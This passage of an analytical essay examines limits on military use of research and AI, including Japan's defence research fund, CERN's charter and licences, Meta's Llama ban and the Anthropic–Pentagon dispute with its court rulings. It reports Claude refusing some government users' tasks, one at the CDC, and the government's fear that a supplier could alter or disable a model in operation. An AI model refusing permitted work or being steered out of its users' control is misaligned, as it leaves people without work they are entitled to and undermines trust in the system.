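The fund pays for basic research, but not for weapons development or for research that only seeks truth for its own sake. According to the ministry's guide, the fund's aim is to discover and develop promising technologies early to secure Japan's technological superiority. AI came first among the 23 themes in the ministry's draft list for 2026, which also included controlling several unmanned vehicles at once.

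The figures up to 2025 come from the Japanese defence ministry (防衛省), in *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025), and the earliest budgets from the ministry's overview of the fund. The 2026 figures come from *大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), an editorial in the regional newspaper Shinano Mainichi Shimbun (信濃毎日新聞). The 2026 budget comes from *日本“軍事研究”資助應徵數激增* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency Sputnik (俄羅斯衛星通訊社) that relays the Japanese agency Kyodo.

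| Year | University applications | Applications from public institutes and companies | Universities' share | Budget (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 51 | 53% | 0.3 |
| 2016 | 23 | 21 | 52% | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 22 | 82 | 21% | 11.0 |
| 2018 | 12 | 61 | 16% | 10.1 |
| 2019 | 9 | 92 | 9% | 10.1 |
| 2020 | 9 | 111 | 8% | 9.5 |
| 2021 | 12 | 79 | 13% | 10.1 |
| 2022 | 11 | 91 | 11% | 10.1 |
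| 2023 | 23 | 96 | 19% | 11.2 |
| 2024 | 44 | 159 | 22% | 10.4 |
| 2025 | 123 | 217 | 36% | 11.4 |
| 2026 | 291 | 269 | 52% | 12.9 |

The ministry assigns each application to the institution of its lead researcher, so the figures leave out university staff who joined an application led by a company. The "universities" category also includes technical colleges and research institutes that universities share.

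University applications fell most sharply in 2016, a year before the council's statement, but this is weak evidence that the statement came too late to matter. Applications from institutes and companies fell just as steeply that year, and the universities' share barely changed. Applicants were probably put off by the fund's tiny size and the failure of most first-year applications.

Universities diverged from other applicants in 2017. The budget rose about eighteenfold that year, and applications from institutes and companies almost quadrupled, but universities sent in 22, one fewer than the year before. If universities had responded to the extra money as the others did, they would have sent in about 90. Their applications then fell to nine, while those from institutes and companies generally kept rising.

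This is the strongest sign from any country discussed here that a civilian-only commitment kept researchers away from military money. But the new money may also have suited companies better. The fund now pays up to ¥2 billion over five years for a single large project, which a company with its own laboratories may find easier to run than a university group would. The effect of the council's statement also can't be separated from that of the debate that produced it. Tatsujiro Suzuki's section on Japan in the paper by Altmann and colleagues describes a major debate among academics after the fund opened, so some universities might have stayed away even without the statement.

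### Why Japanese universities came back

University applications rose from 11 in 2022 to 291 in 2026. The council did not withdraw its commitment during that time, so a repeal can't explain the rise, but there are several other possible explanations. Suzuki wrote in 2025 that the spirit of the council's pledges had survived, although a worsening security situation had led the government to encourage dual-use research.

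One possible explanation for the recent rise in applications is a shortage of money. In an editorial opposing military research, Shinano Mainichi Shimbun blames the decline in state grants since Japan's national universities became separate corporations in 2004, and compares their treatment to starving out a besieged town. The shortage probably matters, but grants were already under pressure when applications were falling between 2017 and 2020, so it can explain the recent rise only if universities held out for years and then gave in.

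Better terms are another explanation. The Chinese magazine Globe (环球杂志), in *日本这盘棋，下得有点大* (2026), reports that in 2025 the ministry added subsidies for researchers' own projects, alongside the research it commissions, and made multi-year contracts more widely available. In 2026 it added medicine to the fund's themes. Subsidies made up 14 of the 47 awards that year, and medicine was the largest field with 11. These changes must account for part of the jump in the last two years, but university applications had already doubled in 2023 and almost doubled again in 2024, before the changes began.

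A ministry official attributed the increase to the ministry's efforts to promote the fund, though officials have a reason to credit their own ministry. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) cites financial pressure, geopolitical instability and a softening of the old anti-war stance. In the table, applications from institutes and companies, which had no comparable taboo to overcome, roughly tripled between 2022 and 2026. This gives some support to the idea of a general change in mood.

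But university applications rose about 26-fold over the same period. If the general increase accounts for a threefold rise, something specific to universities must account for the rest. Many universities may have stayed away partly because others did, and applying became easier once a few respectable ones had done so. According to the editorial, the government also weakened the council by turning it from a state body into a corporation, which gave ministers more room to interfere. On this view, the council's statement held universities back for some years, but only while enough of them chose to follow it.

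Shinshu University, in Nagano, is the best example of a rule at a single institution. It barred its researchers from applying to the fund because someone might use the results for military purposes. It changed this policy in November 2025, and within a year it had won three projects in the next round, including one on storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. Researchers may already have had proposals ready, and their wish to apply may have led the leadership to drop the ban, but in that case the ban would still have been stopping them.

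Shinshu's rule was cruder than any of the German clauses. It forbade applications to one named fund, so nobody had to decide whether hydrogen storage was a peaceful purpose. That probably made it easier to follow than Tübingen's sentence or Darmstadt's eight questions, but it did not restrict military use of research funded by anyone else.

The university says it now reviews applications strictly, but according to the editorial it hasn't made clear how. The 11 universities that won money from the fund for the first time in 2026 included Shinshu, Nagoya, Osaka and Keio. Universities led 30 of the 47 successful projects, up from 20 of 49 the year before. At Nagoya University (2026), staff who want to lead or join a bid have to contact the university's research security office about three weeks in advance.

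## What a charter can do once research is published

A Japanese university that takes no money from the defence ministry's fund still publishes its other work, and the ministry's engineers can read it. The same is true of CERN by treaty, because its convention bans military work and also requires CERN to publish its results.

### A ban that needs a signature

Publication alone can't prohibit military use, "but a contract can", according to CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract*. CERN's knowledge transfer group, which passes the laboratory's technology on to industry, signs three kinds of contract: licences to use a technology, consultancy agreements under which CERN contributes time and expertise, and joint research projects.

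Suppose a company wants to build airport scanners around a CERN particle detector. If it licenses the design, it accepts the ban on military use, and CERN can act against it if the detector turns up in a missile. If it works from the published papers, it has promised CERN nothing. A dispute over the licence would go to arbitration, because CERN, as an intergovernmental organisation, is immune from national courts and so puts an arbitration clause in its contracts (Fluckiger, 2012, *Open Source Licence Task Force Final Report*).

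The task force behind Fluckiger's report recommended that CERN release its software as open source whenever possible, rather than under contracts like these. An open-source licence lets anyone read, change and pass on the code. The task force listed five reasons for making exceptions, including poor code quality and conditions set by a funder, but the risk of military use wasn't one of them.

CERN's *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017) acknowledges in a note that the non-military clause "cannot be enforced" for open-source software, because the owner can't decide what others do with it. The policy prefers a proprietary licence in some cases, such as when a commercial partner wants a specialised program or when adaptations by people outside the field could harm CERN. The second reason could perhaps be stretched to cover weapons, but the policy doesn't do so.

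CERN often has little choice of licence anyway, because most of its software contains components that outsiders wrote. Some open-source licences are copyleft, which means that anyone who passes the program on must give the next user the same rights. A CERN team that builds on a copyleft component can't add a military ban when it releases the result. CERN also can't revoke an open-source licence later. It could still offer the program to a company under a contract that includes the ban, but any competitor could download the open version without accepting the ban.

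On 30 April 1993, CERN put the code of the World Wide Web in the public domain and let anyone "use, duplicate, modify and distribute it" (CERN's *Licensing the Web*). Armed forces, like other organizations, have websites. This doesn't breach CERN's convention, because CERN didn't write the code for them.

Since 2014, CERN has required open-access publication of all its research papers and has run a public portal for data from its experiments. Rolf-Dieter Heuer, then director-general, recalls hesitating over open data because he feared eccentric results and rumours, but he doesn't mention military use.

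CERN's general principles for artificial intelligence also include the rule that "Any use of AI at CERN must be for non-military purposes only". This applies to CERN itself, its personnel and anyone who uses its computing facilities. A visiting physicist therefore may not use CERN's computers to train a program that picks out tanks. But if CERN publishes a program that recognises particle tracks, an arms company that adapts it on its own machines isn't using AI at CERN, so the rule doesn't apply.

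### The Iraqi engineer and the magnet

In 1979 an Iraqi engineer came to CERN and asked the physicist in charge of a large magnet how it was built. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) reports that Jafar Dhia Jafar, the head of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, had sent the engineer.

Iraq wanted magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium. A calutron sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, so they land apart from the heavier ones. The lighter atoms are the kind needed for a bomb. The United States used this method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and the details became public between 1946 and 1956.

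André Gsponer, a physicist who worked on the same experiment, guessed what the questions were for. He left CERN in 1980 to study the military uses of particle physics and tried without success to interest disarmament researchers in the case. After the 1991 Gulf War, pictures showed that Iraq had indeed built calutrons.

The physicist in charge of the magnet, who wanted to remain anonymous, saw nothing special in the visit. The engineer had received only information already in the scientific literature and, as far as the physicist knew, hadn't seen the original engineering plans or CERN's own manufacturing processes. According to a 1995 article by Suren Erkman, Iraq eventually chose a different magnet design. But a picture caption in the 2008 collection names CERN's magnet as one of those that inspired the Iraqi design, so the collection is inconsistent on how much the visit helped.

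Nobody at CERN did military work, and the useful information was already public. This is a good defence of the physicist, but it also supports the argument that charters are powerless.

Still, Iraq thought it worth sending an engineer to ask. A conversation can show which of many published details matter, and a charter could tell staff to refuse that kind of help. But staff would have to recognise the request, and the engineer came as an ordinary visitor to a laboratory that welcomed visitors of every nationality. CERN also couldn't take back what Jafar had learned on several trips there in the 1970s, when he was a physicist working in London. He had published 12 papers on research at the accelerators at CERN and in Birmingham.

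Gsponer also worried that research at CERN could lead to antimatter weapons. CERN's reply relies on physics rather than the charter. When a particle accelerator makes antimatter, only about a billionth of the energy ends up in the antimatter, and the CERN physicist Rolf Landua concluded that "We do not have to worry about military applications" (Live Science's *Will Antimatter Destroy the World?*). Los Alamos National Laboratory lists weapons among the things antimatter could replace, but only if someone finds a cheap and plentiful supply in the distant future. Even then, CERN would be obliged to publish its results on antimatter.

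### From papers to patents

AI research is easier to follow after release than a conversation about a magnet, because patents cite the papers they draw on. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, used these citations to trace computer vision, the field of the image-recognition group. Nature published the study in 2025. They worked in four steps:

1. They took papers from CVPR, the field's leading conference, from 1990 to 2020 and matched them with the patents that cite them. This gave more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents.
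2. They read 100 papers from the last decade of that period, and 100 patents citing them, and noted what kind of data each technology was meant to capture.
3. They drew up a list of words that suggest surveillance and searched all the patents for them. One word was enough to make a patent a "surveillance patent".
4. They counted how many papers such patents cited in each decade.

The close reading gave these results:

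| What the technology targets | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the human body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole human bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Spaces people use, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Not specified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human things | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents, the figures that news reports about the study usually give. The word search showed that, of the 664 papers from the 1990s that any patent cited, half were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the share was 79% of 2,327 papers. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose from about 330 to about 1,840, while the number cited only by other patents grew much less.

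These figures are easy to read too much into, because the study defines surveillance very broadly, as gathering data that someone can connect to a person. The image-recognition group's tumour finder would probably count, since it extracts data about human bodies. The word list includes "army", "military", "combat" and "enemy", but also "office", "street", "hand" and "purchase". The researchers checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often refers to computer memory, but a patent for a gadget that responds to hand gestures would still match.

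The trend is weaker evidence than the reading. A paper counts if any patent citing it contains a listed word, so papers with many citing patents are more likely to count, whatever they are about. Patents have probably also grown longer, which makes each more likely to contain a listed word.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition in a study of papers from 2015 to 2019. It looked only at algorithms, such as facial recognition, that someone could use to watch individuals or groups. It also noted that only a small segment of computer vision may be relevant to any one concern.

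The study provides even less evidence about armies, because Kalluri and colleagues didn't count military patents separately. Their total combines a drone that tracks soldiers with a camera that counts shoppers. In a commentary that Nature published with the study, Jathan Sadowski concluded that it shows close ties between academic research and surveillance by the military, the police and companies, according to Nature Asia (2025). He may be right about the ties. The true military share could also be higher than any patent count would suggest, since armies and their suppliers keep some inventions secret.

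A patent's citation of a paper shows that the invention is connected to it, but not that the inventor would have failed without it. Many patents also never become products.

The study does show how little control a university has over a paper after publication. Thousands of papers, many from leading universities, were cited in patents whose owners didn't need permission to use the ideas. A civil clause at any of these universities wouldn't have prevented those citations.

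In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) studied the 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored computer vision's three main conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched company websites, news reports and public databases for links to military or surveillance work. They found military links for 136 sponsors (29%) and only surveillance links for another 70 (15%). About a third of the sponsors with either kind of link didn't advertise it.

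Some of these sponsors are arms makers, such as Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems and Raytheon, but others are large companies for which defence is one business among many. Garcia and Katirai say that their data show correlation and can't establish that sponsorship leads to any particular weapon. The study does show that companies that work for armies are regularly present where computer-vision researchers release their results.

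### Why open licences allow military use

Even if researchers can't ban military use of a published paper, they may be able to ban it for code, because they keep the copyright when they publish a program and can attach conditions, including a field-of-use restriction.

A program whose licence barred military use would not be open source in the usual sense. *Annexes to the Final Report* (Fluckiger, 2012) lists the ten criteria of the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences. One is that any person or group may use the software, and another is that they may use it in any field of endeavour. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the most widely used copyleft licences, also puts the freedom to run a program "for any purpose" first among its four freedoms.

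Programs today combine components from many authors, and these rules make that easier. If one author banned military use, another banned use by banks and a third banned animal experiments, anyone combining their components would have to check every ban. Fluckiger says lawyers are already reluctant to look at unfamiliar licences, which is one reason CERN's task force recommended a few well-known ones. A hospital's lawyers might therefore turn down the image-recognition group's program because of a clause meant for arms companies.

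Supporters of a ban can answer that this convenience doesn't justify openness to armies. *Civil software licenses*, a proposal for licences with a civil clause, gives a legal reason why a ban might work. Armed forces usually buy weapons from companies instead of building them, and those companies may not have the armed forces' legal immunity. A contractor that built the group's program into a weapon would break the licence, and the group could claim economic harm.

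That is a reasonable argument against a contractor in a country with reliable courts, if the group finds out that its code was used. It probably wouldn't, because weapons makers don't usually publish their source code. The clause would also cover only the code. Copyright doesn't stop somebody from writing an equivalent program independently, so a contractor that read the paper and hired programmers to write its own version would not be bound by the clause.

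Developers also lose track of licence conditions unintentionally. CERN admits that its own development teams rarely consider component licences, and that programming tools sometimes insert outside code that nobody properly identifies. CERN accepts this as long as the software stays inside the laboratory. An army that builds a tool for its own use is in the same position. Even a copyleft licence obliges users to share their changes only if they pass the program on, so the army could keep its version secret without breaking the licence.

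Open weights raise the same problem, and Meta's Llama models are the best-known case. Meta let people download them under its own licence, with an acceptable-use policy that barred military and warfare uses. Llama therefore didn't meet the Open Source Initiative's criteria, although Meta called it open source.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for answering military questions. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and against its policy. It couldn't do much more, because a developer can cut off access to a hosted model but not to one that people have downloaded. The breach became known only because the researchers had described their work in a paper, so the case doesn't show whether the army ever put the tool into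 service.

Within days, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Until then, its ban on military use had probably had the most effect on American contractors, who had reason to fear a lawsuit or a quarrel with Meta, and the least on researchers working for the Chinese army. A university that attached the same condition to its open weights would probably see a similar result, and it would have fewer legal resources than Meta to enforce the condition.

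A restrictive licence gives a law-abiding company's legal department a reason to refuse military uses, and it lets the developer object publicly when somebody ignores it. But it restrains companies and armies roughly in proportion to how much they worry about the developer's reaction.

### What the institution can still withhold

Once the image-recognition group has published its paper, code and weights, its university can still refuse to help an arms company adapt the program. It can also require a promise of non-military use in every contract for unreleased work, as CERN does.

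Companies sponsor the conferences even though anyone can read the papers online without paying for a stand, which suggests they want more than the publications. According to Garcia and Katirai, sponsors also come to recruit staff and show their products. But packages at the European conference, one of the three, cost only £5,000 to £17,500 in 2020, so an arms maker's sponsorship there is only weak evidence that it badly needs the researchers.

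Research with an entirely civilian purpose can still help a surveillance company. A competition at the same 2020 conference aimed to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company, paid the prizes of €1,000 for first place and €500 each for second and third, and helped label the images. The 151 participants submitted more than 1,800 entries. Garcia and Katirai point out that a company that sells face recognition for use on Palestinians has an obvious interest in accuracy on darker skin.

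AnyVision's work was surveillance, but an arms company could sponsor a fairness contest in the same way. A charter clause that covered only a project's purpose wouldn't stop a university team from entering, because fairness is a peaceful aim, but one that also covered the sponsor might.

Withholding data is more promising, at least in principle. Garcia and Katirai found that 79% of sponsors in the business of collecting and labelling data had military or surveillance links, mainly through contracts with defence and law enforcement agencies. The group is small, since the percentage fits 11 companies out of 14, but the finding suggests that agencies pay for labelled examples, which they can't get from a published method.

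However, universities don't necessarily have the data an army wants. The image-recognition group can withhold its lung scans, and must anyway to protect patients' privacy, but a drone maker needs pictures of vehicles. Withholding data would matter more for a group that had spent years collecting satellite images of farmland or recordings of crowds.

Know-how is the hardest to judge. It includes what the Iraqi engineer may have wanted to learn from a conversation, and everything else the group knows about its program but never wrote down. Less of it stays unwritten as research becomes more open. Funders and journals increasingly expect groups to publish working code, documentation and reusable data so that others can check their results. Each of these improvements makes it easier for a hospital or an arms company to use the program without the group's help.

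## Whether AI companies' limits on military use hold

An AI company that hasn't released its model can refuse to supply it, so it has much more bargaining power than a university that has already published its research.

### What hosting adds

Suppose the image-recognition group leaves the university, founds a company and sells its program as a hosted model. The air force uploads drone footage and gets back a list of the vehicles in it. The company can ban targeting in the contract and check whether the uploaded footage starts to come from a battlefield. It can also train the next version not to recognise tanks, or close the account.

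Of these powers, a university has only the contract, and Meta had only a licence once people had downloaded its Llama models.

These powers are weaker when the model runs on someone else's machines. An air force with secret footage will probably want the program on its own network, where the company can't monitor it or switch it off. Something similar happened with Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon has used a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared Claude Gov's safeguards with those of the commercial version.

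| Power | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Full usage policy | A shorter usage policy |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in | A safeguard records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and can't step in |
| Training | Anthropic trains every version | Anthropic trains every version, and the Pentagon tests each one before using it |
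| Cut-off | Anthropic can stop serving a customer | Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model in use |

The Pentagon therefore had a model whose maker could shape it beforehand but not control it afterwards.

Anthropic's limits were also narrow. Its policy for military customers allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Unlike a German civil clause, these two prohibitions applied to the army itself.

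### From broad bans to narrow ones

AI companies used to promise stricter limits on military use. When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders got Google to promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to Time magazine. In 2018 Google published AI principles that listed weapons among the applications it would not pursue. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned "military and warfare" uses in its usage policy.

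OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. The Intercept, which spotted the change, reported that OpenAI still prohibited using its services to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA.

The new rule is harder to apply than the old one. The ban on "military and warfare" use worked much like the funder test, because the customer's identity settled most cases. Under a ban on harm, someone has to decide whether a program that lists vehicles in drone footage harms anyone, or whether only the officer who orders the strike does.

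Google dropped its 2018 list of forbidden AI applications in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI. In 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to Time. DeepMind employees had no senate where they could vote on the change, and nobody outside Google could hold it to the 2018 list.

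Anthropic also relaxed its limits, though not as far. It loosened its terms for national security customers, and in late 2025 it offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. By early 2026 it was arguing with the Pentagon over the last two prohibitions.

### Two prohibitions and a deadline

For most of two years the prohibitions caused little trouble. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

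That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails why the company would keep two of them, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic thought Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. It also thought AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

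The argument about weapons is technical and would no longer apply if a later model proved reliable enough. The argument about surveillance directly challenges "any lawful use". If Congress wrote the law before a machine could combine millions of people's records, that phrase permits uses Congress never considered. The Pentagon could reply that changing the law is Congress's job, not a supplier's.

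On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but also said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term.

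Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude its products from defence systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

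Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company, even if unrelated to defence.

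The formal decisions are dated 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had handled the talks, was still negotiating. He sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close here". Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic said the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about working with it. Anthropic risked losing existing customers who did not object to its policy, whereas a university that keeps its civil clause forgoes a new grant.

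### The California ruling

The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained to the appeals court, so the company had to sue in two places. Judge Lin, who heard the California case, suspended the measures in March and ruled on them on 27 August.

The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Lin found no evidence for the first claim, and the government stopped relying on it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic after the company's criticism in the press.

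Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The two prohibitions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. She also held that the government had denied Anthropic a proper chance to respond beforehand, and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Interest within the government in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the National Security Agency had started to use, made the government's fear of sabotage look less genuine.

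Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to the ruling on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". An officer planning an operation does need to know whether the software will work, and a supplier's good character does not guarantee that.

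Anthropic won almost everything it asked for, but the ruling did little to protect its limits on military use. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and her earlier order had not required it to use Claude. So even on the reading most favourable to Anthropic, a supplier has the right to argue for its limits in public without being blacklisted, but an army that dislikes those limits may buy from another supplier.

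### Control as the security risk

The second case concerned a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under that law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

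On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The opening pages of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) and the later passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on an AI news site, give the argument:

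1. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its function.
2. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing things the company doesn't want it to do. These have more than once blocked tasks that government users requested.
3. The company's motives are irrelevant. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."
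4. Anthropic can't switch off a model already in use, but the Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic trains those too.
5. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. It could therefore exclude Claude altogether instead of examining every use by every contractor.

When Anthropic put Claude on Pentagon systems, it lost the ability to monitor use and cut off access that it would have had as the host. It kept the contract and the training. The majority treated the training as a security risk in itself, and the company's refusal to change the contract as a reason to act on that risk. Under this reasoning, making a supplier's limit more effective also makes the supplier look more dangerous. A limit that exists only on paper worries an army less, because the software will still do what the army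 asks.

Suppose the image-recognition company sells its program to the air force and trains it to ignore ambulances. Even if the company discloses this, the majority's definition seems to cover the restriction, because the company has designed the product not to perform a function the customer may want. A court might find that the restriction posed no risk to national security, but the company could no longer rely on its good intentions.

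The second step is probably the weakest, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government had already conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models. The California ruling describes only one refusal in detail. It happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit mentioned more than one such occasion, so there may be stronger examples.

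The fourth step is better because testing can only sample what a model does. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and Lin criticised the government for never explaining why those tests wouldn't be enough. But at the hearing in May, Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic's own case for banning autonomous weapons was that Claude isn't reliable enough, so it is awkward for the company to argue that tests could settle how Claude will behave.

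It is also unclear whether signing the contract would have removed the risk. In the California case, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the measures just by accepting the terms. If so, the contract term mattered mainly as a sign of whether Anthropic would cooperate.

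The two courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
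| Notice after the decision | Violated due process | Acceptable, given the urgency |
| Outcome for the designation | Set aside | Upheld |

Katsas wrote that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts' disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile because both were judging events in the same two weeks. Hegseth's public ban on doing business with Anthropic may have been a punishment, and the narrower exclusion from Pentagon systems might have followed anyway. But Lin thought the government had failed to show that it would have gone so far over the contract alone.

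Neither result gave legal protection to the limits themselves. *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, offered a way to protect them by arguing that a developer's choices about how to design its model, including the safeguards, are protected speech. Lin relied on what Anthropic had told the Pentagon and the public about its red lines, and the D.C. Circuit majority treated the safeguards as a property of a product.

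### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Henderson's dissent was mainly about the word "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list in the 2018 law that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Lawyers often read a general word in such a list as covering the same sort of thing as the specific words before it. She read "manipulate" this way, as covering acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. She concluded that Congress didn't mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

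This seems to fit what Anthropic did. It told the Pentagon in writing which uses it prohibited, gave its reasons, and offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, none of which a saboteur would do.

The majority has a reasonable reply based on the text, since the older law that Lin applied refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, and Congress chose broader words in 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements showed which threats the law was for.

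Henderson also considered the next supplier, which would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". This is the strongest practical objection to the majority's ruling. Before the ruling, a company that refused a contract term risked losing the contract. Now it also risks being excluded from the work of other Pentagon contractors, which may cost it more than the contract was worth. This risk affects even companies that haven't been designated, because they can see what happened to Anthropic.

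The appeals court's majority didn't think it was the court's job to prevent this. Katsas wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That is a fair point about the role of judges in war, but the competing risks include what the military itself might do with AI, and the officials balancing them are the ones the limits were meant to restrain.

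On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, also warned of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

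By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands until the court agrees to a rehearing.

### What a supplier can see

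A prohibition is only useful if the supplier can find out when someone breaks it. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, so it learns how the military uses the model from customers, contractors and the press.

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor as one of his reasons for the designation. He wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

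Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Lin found that the government's file didn't show what the executive had been worried about, which could have been Claude's ability to do the task or the task's legality or morality. Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop the use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

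Asking questions is the main way for a supplier that can't monitor use to check that a customer is keeping to the contract. In this case a question was used as evidence that the supplier was a security risk, which gives other companies with limits in their contracts good reason to ask fewer questions.

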